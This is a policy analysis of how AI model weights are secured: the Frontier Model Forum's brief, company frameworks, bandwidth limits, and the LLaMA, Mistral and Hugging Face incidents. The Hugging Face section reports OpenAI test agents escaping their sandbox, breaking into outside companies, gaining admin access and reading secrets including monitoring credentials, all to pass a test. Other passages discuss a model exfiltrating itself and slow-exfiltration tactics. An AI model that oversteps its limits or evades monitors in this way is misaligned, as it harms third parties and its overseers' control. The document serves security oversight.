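Suppose a developer keeps the weights of its best model on a training cluster, in a backup at a second site, and with one cloud partner. A regulator requires developers to follow the brief and sends an auditor to check six of its recommendations.

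| Recommendation | Could the auditor pass or fail it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 or later for data in transit | Yes | Settings on each link; an attempt to connect with an older version |
| Strong encryption of stored weights, such as AES-256 | Yes, for every copy the auditor knows about | Storage and backup settings; sample files read straight from disk |
| Two administrators for security-critical tasks | Only once someone has listed the tasks | Access rules; past approvals; an attempt by one administrator to export the weights alone |
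| Appropriate tools to monitor staff and detect anomalies | Fail if there are none; a pass is a matter of opinion | Logs; records of alerts; a staged copy of a large dummy file |
| A licence that extends security controls to the distributor | Yes for the contract, only partly for its enforcement | The signed terms; inspection reports; a visit to the cloud partner |
| Defence in depth | No | Design documents and attack tests, which support a judgement but settle nothing |

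Auditing TLS gives the clearest result because the Forum specified a version number. Encryption at rest is harder to check because an auditor can only examine listed copies of the weights, and the Forum doesn't ask companies to keep a list. If an auditor knows of three copies and a researcher has left a fourth on a test server, the audit will miss it. A registry of copies would extend the check from known locations to the whole company.

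Two-person approval applies only to "security-critical tasks", a phrase the developer can interpret narrowly. The developer might apply the rule to changes in its login system but not to the export of checkpoints, which researchers do every day. It could then truthfully tell the auditor that every task it classes as critical needs approval from two people.

The monitoring test would be more revealing. An engineer who has agreed to help copies a dummy file as large as the weights to an unusual destination at night, and the auditor waits to see whether anyone notices and how soon. An alert within ten minutes is clearly good and a month without one is clearly bad, but the Forum sets no time limit between the two. The auditor would have to choose one, and the developer could dispute it.

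To check compliance with the licence, the auditor has to examine a company that may be outside the regulator's authority. Unless the contract gives the provider a right of inspection that it can share, the auditor may only be able to read the company's promise. Defence in depth is also hard to audit, because two layers may fail together if both depend on the same administrator's account, and only an expert who studies the design can find that out.

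The recommendations that are easiest to check do the least to stop a serious thief. Any competent web company already uses modern TLS, and few attackers would try to steal terabytes by tapping an encrypted connection. The controls that would stop a bribed engineer are harder to check as written, but more precise wording would fix much of this. An auditor could test "no one person can export the full weights" in an afternoon, and "an alert reaches a human within one hour of any bulk copy" overnight.

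### Why the brief would not work as a law

Making the brief compulsory would require several additions. The brief doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, so a company that follows every recommendation still can't tell a regulator whether it should withstand a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Each of RAND's five security levels specifies the kind of attacker it should stop. The brief also has no levels, so a start-up with a modest model gets the same advice as a company whose model can break into hardened networks. It sets no deadlines, even for software fixes, although attackers exploit the delay between a flaw's publication and its repair.

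Companies do not have to prove that they follow the Frontier Model Forum's baseline practices. The Forum favours independent audits "even when not required", and says they let companies demonstrate compliance and find gaps. But audits are optional, and a company that has one picks the auditor and can keep the results private.

The brief also omits some of the defences that matter most for weights: confidential computing, limits on how fast data can leave, and moving copies onto a small number of monitored systems. RAND had already recommended all three. The brief mentions physical security in its introduction but makes no separate recommendation on it.

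The Forum answers that it never offered the brief as a rule. It calls the recommendations "a starting point for greater public understanding of frontier AI security" and adds that they may not suit every firm or situation. This is a fair defence of a voluntary document, but if the same text were law, almost any developer could claim to comply, because much of it recommends measures only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", or recommends only considering them.

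The brief is more useful to a regulator as evidence of what the industry considers ordinary practice. Six competing companies have jointly recommended two-person approval, insider monitoring and encryption of every backup. A developer that lets one administrator remove the weights alone would find it hard to call a ban on this extreme or unworkable.

### What the Forum has added since

The Forum promised in 2024 that later briefs would cover specific practices in more depth. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, but none of the later titles concerned protecting weights. Its *AI Security Workstream* page lists only two publications after the original brief, one on using AI for cyber defence and one on distillation, which does not involve taking a model's weights.

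Two of the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports cover related topics but not the security of model weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards in models and the systems around them, but not organisational security. A February 2026 report on cyber risk, part of the *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series, excludes measures that protect the models themselves, such as secure access protocols.

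According to the Forum's cyber report, some members judge how dangerous a model is by whether it can break into a target protected by "best practice", although there is limited consensus on what that phrase means. The remark is about the victims of AI-assisted attacks, but the members' own data centres are also targets, so a regulator can't assume that the members agree on how to protect them.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, explains how it works. One of the three categories of information covers threats of unauthorised access to models, including who the attackers are and how they operate. If someone tried to steal Anthropic's weights, Anthropic could warn Google before the same group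 tried to steal Google's. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The agreement is the Forum's most practical contribution to protecting weights since 2024, although it doesn't require any company to improve its controls and helps only the six that signed.

The same brief says any legal duty to report incidents should use narrow definitions, because too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones. It says near misses and early warning signs should generally be reported through voluntary channels. It also wants deadlines to leave time for proper analysis, though the Forum proposes no figure. Two days later, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop for which the Forum had slides of the same title. The slides add that the Forum has no part in mandatory reporting.

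These worries are reasonable for reporting in general, but they apply poorly to weight theft. The first sign of a theft will often be ambiguous, such as a large unexplained transfer. Under the Forum's approach, this might count as an early warning sign, which the company could share only with its peers until it was sure. By then the thief could have been running the model for months. A well-known answer to the objection to short deadlines is to ask for a brief first notice and let the analysis follow. GDPR, one of the frameworks the Forum suggests, does this for personal data, with the first notice due within 72 hours.

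The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) is mainly about protecting users from attackers who trick their agents, for example by hiding instructions in an email. The Forum wants deployers to run agents in isolated environments, give them as little access as possible, watch for odd behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. It also recognises that agents working inside an organisation can become insider threats. A developer that applied these practices to the agents on its own research cluster would make its weights safer.

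The Forum's brief describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, and suggests that in riskier uses no agent should have all three. This protects against an outsider who hijacks the agent, since the outsider needs untrusted content to carry the instructions. A model that tried to copy itself out would need only access to the weights and an external connection, which the rule still allows together. For agents near weights, the rule would have to forbid that pair.

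**Testimony to Congress.** A day after the agents brief, Meserole appeared before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and discussed the hacking skills of new models and the danger of distillation, but not the theft of weights. On securing AI systems, Meserole cited the 2024 brief for the view that new AI capabilities do not demand "novel security practices", but that brief opens by calling for "a blend of existing and novel security approaches". Meserole did allow for adapting old methods, and the claim is probably right for stopping ordinary criminals. Defending against the best state hackers is much harder, and RAND thought companies would need specialised hardware that did not yet exist to do it.

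So the baseline for weights has not changed after two years of further work. Meserole also pointed to a project at INCITS, an American standards body, to write a standard for managing frontier AI risks. The project could eventually produce firmer requirements.

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google, on a new standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

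Certified auditors would supply part of what the 2024 brief lacks, provided they had something more precise than the brief to audit against. Nobody has yet set out what the new body could do to a company that failed an assessment. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the plan, describes it as an attempt to create a body with more power to act than the Forum. It also quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation. Meta is a Forum member but is not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

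## The security levels AI companies set for themselves

The Forum's brief lists security measures but doesn't specify which attackers they should stop or which models need them. Developers address both points, in varying detail, in their frontier AI frameworks, published documents in which a company explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, including the theft of weights. Most began as voluntary promises, although some American states now require large developers to publish one. A company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had nine versions since September 2023, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

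### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic is the easiest company to examine because it published a long account of its weight security in May 2025. At that time its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered like RAND's security levels but are a separate scale. ASL-3 has one standard for making a model hard to misuse and another for protecting its weights.

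Anthropic required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company adopted ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it had not established that the model could do this but could no longer rule it out. Experts Anthropic consulted said that most of the ways a model could help with such weapons involve repeated exchanges over a long period. Theft matters because a developer can notice these exchanges on its own service but not on a thief's machines.

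The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To meet it, the company introduced more than 100 new controls, of which it described four in some detail:

- **Outbound bandwidth limits** restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control experimental and its own version preliminary.
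- **Two-party control** applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires.
- **Software allowlisting** stops staff devices from running any program the company has not approved.
- **Stricter code review** covers the code that handles weights and security. Some changes need extra reviewers, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and a named team is responsible for each critical part.

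The security levels companies set for themselves are firmer than the Forum's recommendations. The Forum let companies decide which tasks were critical enough to require two-person approval, while Anthropic applied the rule to every employee who wants access to the weights.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, so that the extra reviews don't slow its engineers down. This is reasonable if the threat is a human attacker, but Claude is a weaker check on code written by another copy of Claude.

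Other controls are common practice in security-conscious companies. Anthropic said in its October 2024 plans that it would plant fake model weights to catch intruders, and it confirmed in its 2025 report that it uses decoys. Cloud partners that run its models must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protections against insiders and access approval. Security and "security-adjacent" staff made up 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees, just within the 5 to 10 per cent its standard anticipated and close to the share RAND recommends for SL3.

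According to the report, Anthropic still had exceptions to its controls and ways around them, which it planned to reduce. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, which the report doesn't describe.

### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some employees. It covers state-backed hackers only when they use broad techniques not aimed specifically at Anthropic. It excludes state programmes that target the company, and about ten non-state groups that have comparable resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

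Anthropic classes insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request it temporarily. Of the two, ASL-3 covers only basic insiders, so an engineer who works on the training cluster every day falls outside the standard, even if the engineer's plan for stealing the weights is crude. Two-party control should still hinder such a person, although Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against them.

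Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor and recorded it publicly, and it may only have clarified an existing intention. But the episode shows a weakness of any standard a company writes for itself, because the company can narrow the standard shortly before having to meet it.

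The definitions also appear in a footnote about Anthropic's own employees, so it is unclear how they apply to a cloud partner's technicians, who may maintain the machines that process Anthropic's weights.

On RAND's scale, ASL-3 is somewhat below SL3. Both should stop a crime syndicate, but SL3 should also stop a disgruntled employee with inside access.

Anthropic excludes the strongest attackers because it expects testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This makes sense for the danger that triggered ASL-3, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that mainly brings novices closer to those scientists' level. The argument is much weaker for a model that can break into hardened networks or speed up AI research, because a state would gain a great deal from stealing it.

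### How a bandwidth limit gains time

The minimum time to copy a file over a network is the file's size divided by the connection's speed. File sizes are measured in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A file of one terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) can copy it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

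| Size of the stolen file | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 100 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

Nobody can reliably investigate an alert and cut a connection in 13 minutes, but a competent team should manage it in nine days. If a thief can make do with a tenth of the file, as RAND advises defenders to assume, the team has 22 hours instead of nine days.

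A company can work backwards from this to choose its limit. If it needs three days to notice and stop a theft, and 100 GB would be enough for a usable model, the limit has to be below about 3 Mbit/s. It must also apply to the combined traffic leaving the protected systems, since ten connections of 10 Mbit/s each would together let out a terabyte in 22 hours.

A thief can avoid causing a spike in traffic by sending the weights slowly. At 1 Mbit/s, 100 GB takes about nine days and a terabyte about three months, and skilled intruders often stay in a network for longer than that. Defenders therefore need to track the total data each machine has sent as well as how fast it is sending.

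Text takes up so little space that a tight limit on outgoing data need not interrupt a chatbot. A 10 Mbit/s connection can carry roughly a quarter of a million tokens of plain English every second. But a limit low enough to stop a theft would also stop a company's own large transfers, such as backups and copies of a model for a new region, which look much like a theft. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about such limits.

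In 2025 Anthropic's limits on outbound data were not yet low enough to rely on. The company expected them to become so restrictive "over time" that a thief could hardly finish stealing the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking through most other defences. Introducing the limits had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped in 2026

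Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ended that commitment as a promise the company would keep whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 keeps this structure:

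| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
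| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Research projects on extreme security; central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and protection against insiders with the highest access |

ASL-3 therefore remains a minimum. Anthropic also still plans to match it for models that could help develop new kinds of weapons, even though it believes the industry as a whole would probably need SL4 by then. SL4 is meant to protect against the state-backed operations that ASL-3 excludes. For models that automate research, the recommendation also covers malicious insiders with full access, including the chief executive, almost all of whom ASL-3 excludes.

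Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it applies less well to protecting weights, because a stolen model may go to the kind of reckless competitor that Anthropic is worried about. Better security therefore helps preserve the lead the argument depends on. The argument still has some force at SL4, because RAND expected that level to slow a company's work considerably.

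Anthropic has promised that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it doesn't promise to wait until it has.

The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future safety levels. Anthropic found the lists "overly rigid" and now asks developers to argue that particular attackers would not succeed. This brings the policy closer to RAND's outcome-based levels, but someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to decide.

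Anthropic now puts its specific security plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. As of 19 October 2026, it aimed to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company describes its goals as ambitious targets rather than hard commitments, and it has already moved some of them. In May 2026 it delayed part of its research on extreme security to September so that staff could focus on the broader list.

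That research includes a trial of working on isolated networks, which RAND recommends for SL5. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slowed the work, though they lacked matching physical security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a system that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This could support a bandwidth limit, since a thief with no other way to get the weights out might hide pieces of them in the answers sent to users.

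Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, some months before the date of its main security target. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but on its own timetable it could have a model that needs SL4 before it finishes improving its current defences. On 30 November it announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security and safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

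### OpenAI and the "Critical" rating

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These earlier safeguards matter for weight security because a thief can steal a checkpoint long before launch.

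In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The 2025 framework did not specify the security controls such a model would need, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them. That is a stronger commitment than any in Anthropic's current plan, but an auditor can check only whether development has stopped. For High models, the framework groups its controls by type, such as access management and supply-chain security, and does not list the attackers they should stop.

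OpenAI had to apply the rule when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High, and that the company responded to Astra's possible Critical rating with more testing of its safeguards and security controls.

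Eleven days later OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By then another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had also stopped its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Abdullahi notes in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the company gave no date for resuming the run and that nobody yet knew whether the emergency safeguards would become permanent rules.

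OpenAI's response shows that a Critical rating can have real consequences, since interrupting a major training run is expensive. The response leaves unclear how well the company protected Astra's weights. More testing could make theft much harder or merely confirm existing weaknesses, and OpenAI did not say which attackers its controls should withstand. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a chapter on managing security risks and sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

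### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Google DeepMind links its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI do. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate such research. The company adopts the general aim of each level but does not commit to RAND's lists of measures.

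| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Link to RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | Under ASL-3: criminals, corporate spies, employees without access to weights, untargeted state hacking | Under ASL-3: targeted state operations, insiders with access | Recommends SL4 to the industry for the most capable models |
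| OpenAI (April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026) | High or Critical capability | No list | No list | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; faster or automated AI research | Those matching the recommended level | Those above it | SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability |

The companies disagree about how much protection the same danger requires. For a model that helps with weapons, Google DeepMind sets SL2, which should stop professional hackers working alone or opportunistically, while Anthropic sets ASL-3, which should also stop organised crime. For automated research, however, both name SL4 as a recommendation for the field. A regulator could reasonably start from that agreement, since neither company can easily call the level absurd.

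The other three companies have published less specific standards. In its August 2025 framework, xAI says its security is enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, which implicitly excludes state attackers. In its February 2025 framework, Amazon promises to protect weights and safeguards from unauthorised access once a model crosses a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated research, but it does not rank attackers.

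Meta's framework, also from February 2025, would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it against hacking and exfiltration. For a critical-risk model, Meta would stop development and limit access to a few experts, but would protect the model against hacking and exfiltration only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. This qualification is odd because it applies to the more dangerous model. It would also be hard to enforce as law because the developer knows best what is commercially practicable for it.

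### How outsiders rate the companies

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the frameworks of twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from established risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so even the leaders could improve considerably by adopting what their competitors already do.

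The scores are for the companies' documents, not their actual security, so a company could score well with a precise framework that its staff ignored. The scores also cover all severe risks, of which weight theft is only one. Since the study, Anthropic has replaced its policy and OpenAI has begun to replace its own.

Estimates of actual security are much rarer. The anonymous estimates in the *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If these are right, Anthropic has roughly achieved the protection it promised, since its ASL-3 standard covers most SL3 attackers but not insiders with access to the weights. The larger gap would then be between that promise and the SL4 security it recommends for more capable models.

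### Secrecy and outside review

Companies withhold much of the evidence that would settle such questions. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid revealing too much about its current defences to attackers. The second reason is sound for some details. A thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit would know how slowly to copy the file, and one who had a list of temporary exceptions would know where to begin. The reason is weaker for general facts, such as which classes of attacker the company has tested itself against, and Anthropic has already published the list of attackers that ASL-3 excludes.

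A company can also withhold information from the public while sharing it with others. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Version 3.0 of its policy also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It requires this review only when a report covers models that can dramatically accelerate research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed for legal reasons, then publish their opinion of its argument and of what the company left out of the public version.

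In one such review, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used confidential access to assess part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. It published the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

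METR's review concerned models that might act against their developer's wishes, so it is not an audit of weight security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security in less than a page of the section METR reviewed. Reading a report also cannot replace testing the security by trying to break in. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from attacking a data centre.

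Anthropic already hires outside specialists to attack its systems, so it has accepted that some outsiders can see its defences. The remaining step is to let someone other than the company choose the testers and publish a result, such as the class of attacker the testers simulated and whether they reached the weights. That would tell the public far more than a certificate does while revealing very little that would help a thief.

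In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues for laws requiring testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them, including who should pay and how to protect their independence.

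## Three incidents: LLaMA, Mistral's leaked model and the Hugging Face breach

RAND's levels and the companies' standards are mostly designed to stop people who break in or abuse their jobs. In the two best-known losses of model weights, Meta and Mistral each gave a model to outsiders, and someone published the file. Neither loss required a break-in or a disloyal employee at the developer. In the third incident, OpenAI's models broke into several companies' systems, but no weights are known to have been lost.

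### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and licensed it for non-commercial research. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Approved applicants could download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

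On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent link to the model on the anonymous message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. CyberScoop reported that someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page for the model on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the decision to share the model with researchers. The spokesperson did not say whether an approved researcher had passed on a copy or someone had obtained approval under false pretences, but in either case Meta would have sent out the file itself.

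Meta then relied on copyright to get the material removed from websites. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, accused a GitHub project of hosting the material or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the original project and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. Such notices can get material removed from websites that comply, but they can't recall copies shared by torrent. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program sets their values.

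In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), put "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given its "seemingly minimal" protections, and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Their suspicion gained some support in July, when Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2.

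Much of the letter was about LLaMA writing scam messages on request, which is a separate problem from the security of its weights. But the senators also asked the questions a regulator would need to ask after any such leak: how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, what safeguards it had used and how it had tracked the copies.

Meta's surest way to prevent the leak would have been not to distribute the weights. The senators asked whether it had considered letting researchers send queries to a model on Meta's machines, or work with the model there in a restricted environment. Allowing only queries would have ruled out most research on the model's internals, but a restricted environment could have allowed much of it. Stricter vetting would have helped less, because a single recipient could still leak the file. If each of 100 recipients had an independent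 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent.

Marking each copy would only have identified the source of the leak. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked package still contained a code unique to the leaker, included for tracing leaks, but Meta does not appear to have confirmed this. If the report is right, the code did not deter the leaker or slow the file's spread.

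With a registry of copies, Meta would have known who held the weights on 3 March, and so whom to question. The registry could not have listed the copies people made from the torrent.

### The Mistral model called "miqu", January 2024

At the end of January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Its 70 billion weights would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the uploader posted only quantised versions, in which each weight is rounded to a few bits. At four bits per weight, the file is about 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

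Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, a French AI company. It used Mistral's prompt format, and its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a closed-weight model that the company offered only through an online interface. Users couldn't tell from the answers who had leaked the model.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X on 31 January, a few days after the upload. He said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which the company had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2 to start working with selected customers quickly. Unlike Meta, Mistral did not demand removal. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting the company.

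A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy. Mensch did not explain how this one worked or whether each customer's copy had a different mark. Mistral would have needed different marks to identify the customer from the watermark, since a shared mark would prove only that the model was Mistral's. Even an individual mark probably could not have identified the employee. Mensch knew within days that the leak came from a customer's employee, which suggests that Mistral had either individual marks or some other lead, such as a confession.

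The leak could not have happened if the customer had used the model through Mistral's interface. The customer may have needed to run the model on its own hardware, and confidential computing was not yet mature enough to keep its staff from reading the weights. Ordinary controls at the customer, such as limiting who could copy the file and requiring a second person's approval, would at least have made it harder for one enthusiastic employee to leak the model alone.

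A registry would have listed each early-access customer, the version it received and the machines where it was supposed to keep it. Combined with individual watermarks, these records would have identified the customer whose copy leaked, whereas the registry alone would have given Mistral only a list of suspects. Mistral could also have used the registry to see which customers still held an old model that it no longer needed them to have, and asked for those copies back to reduce the number that could leak.

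### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them pass the test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research counted 700 agents that took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

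At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). They also obtained passwords and keys for production systems, along with some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models. An intruder who could replace those models could distribute sabotaged versions to everyone who downloads them from the site.

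OpenAI (2026) found that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents also used a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud company, to launch attacks on Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief said the customer had left an opening to the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*.

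The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. Those credentials might help someone stealing weights to hide the theft.

Neither Hugging Face's first disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report mentions any theft of weights. Most models on Hugging Face are open-weight, but customers also store private ones there. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account. The file came from a cybersecurity test, but the download shows that the agents could access some customers' private files, and they may have been able to access private weights too.

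It is harder to tell how close the agents came to OpenAI's own weights. The cluster they took over supported the virtual machines in which agents act. A model's weights are normally kept on the separate machines that run the model, so escaping from a test environment does not by itself give an agent access to its weights. But an agent with administrator access and hundreds of secrets may be able to reach those machines. OpenAI does not say in its technical report whether any of the secrets gave access to weights.

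The agents were trying to pass a test, and copying weights would not have helped them. The lack of a theft is therefore not very reassuring, because a human intruder with the same access might have gone for the weights first.

**How long did detection take?** OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
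| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage; it resumes cyber tests two days later |
| 8 July | The agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
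| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert on OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in it nine days after the break-in began and nearly two months after the first warning signs. The alert of 19 July concerned a new attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of their role from the victim, which had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

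OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after the alert. The slow part was detection, which reporting deadlines would not have sped up because they usually run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident.

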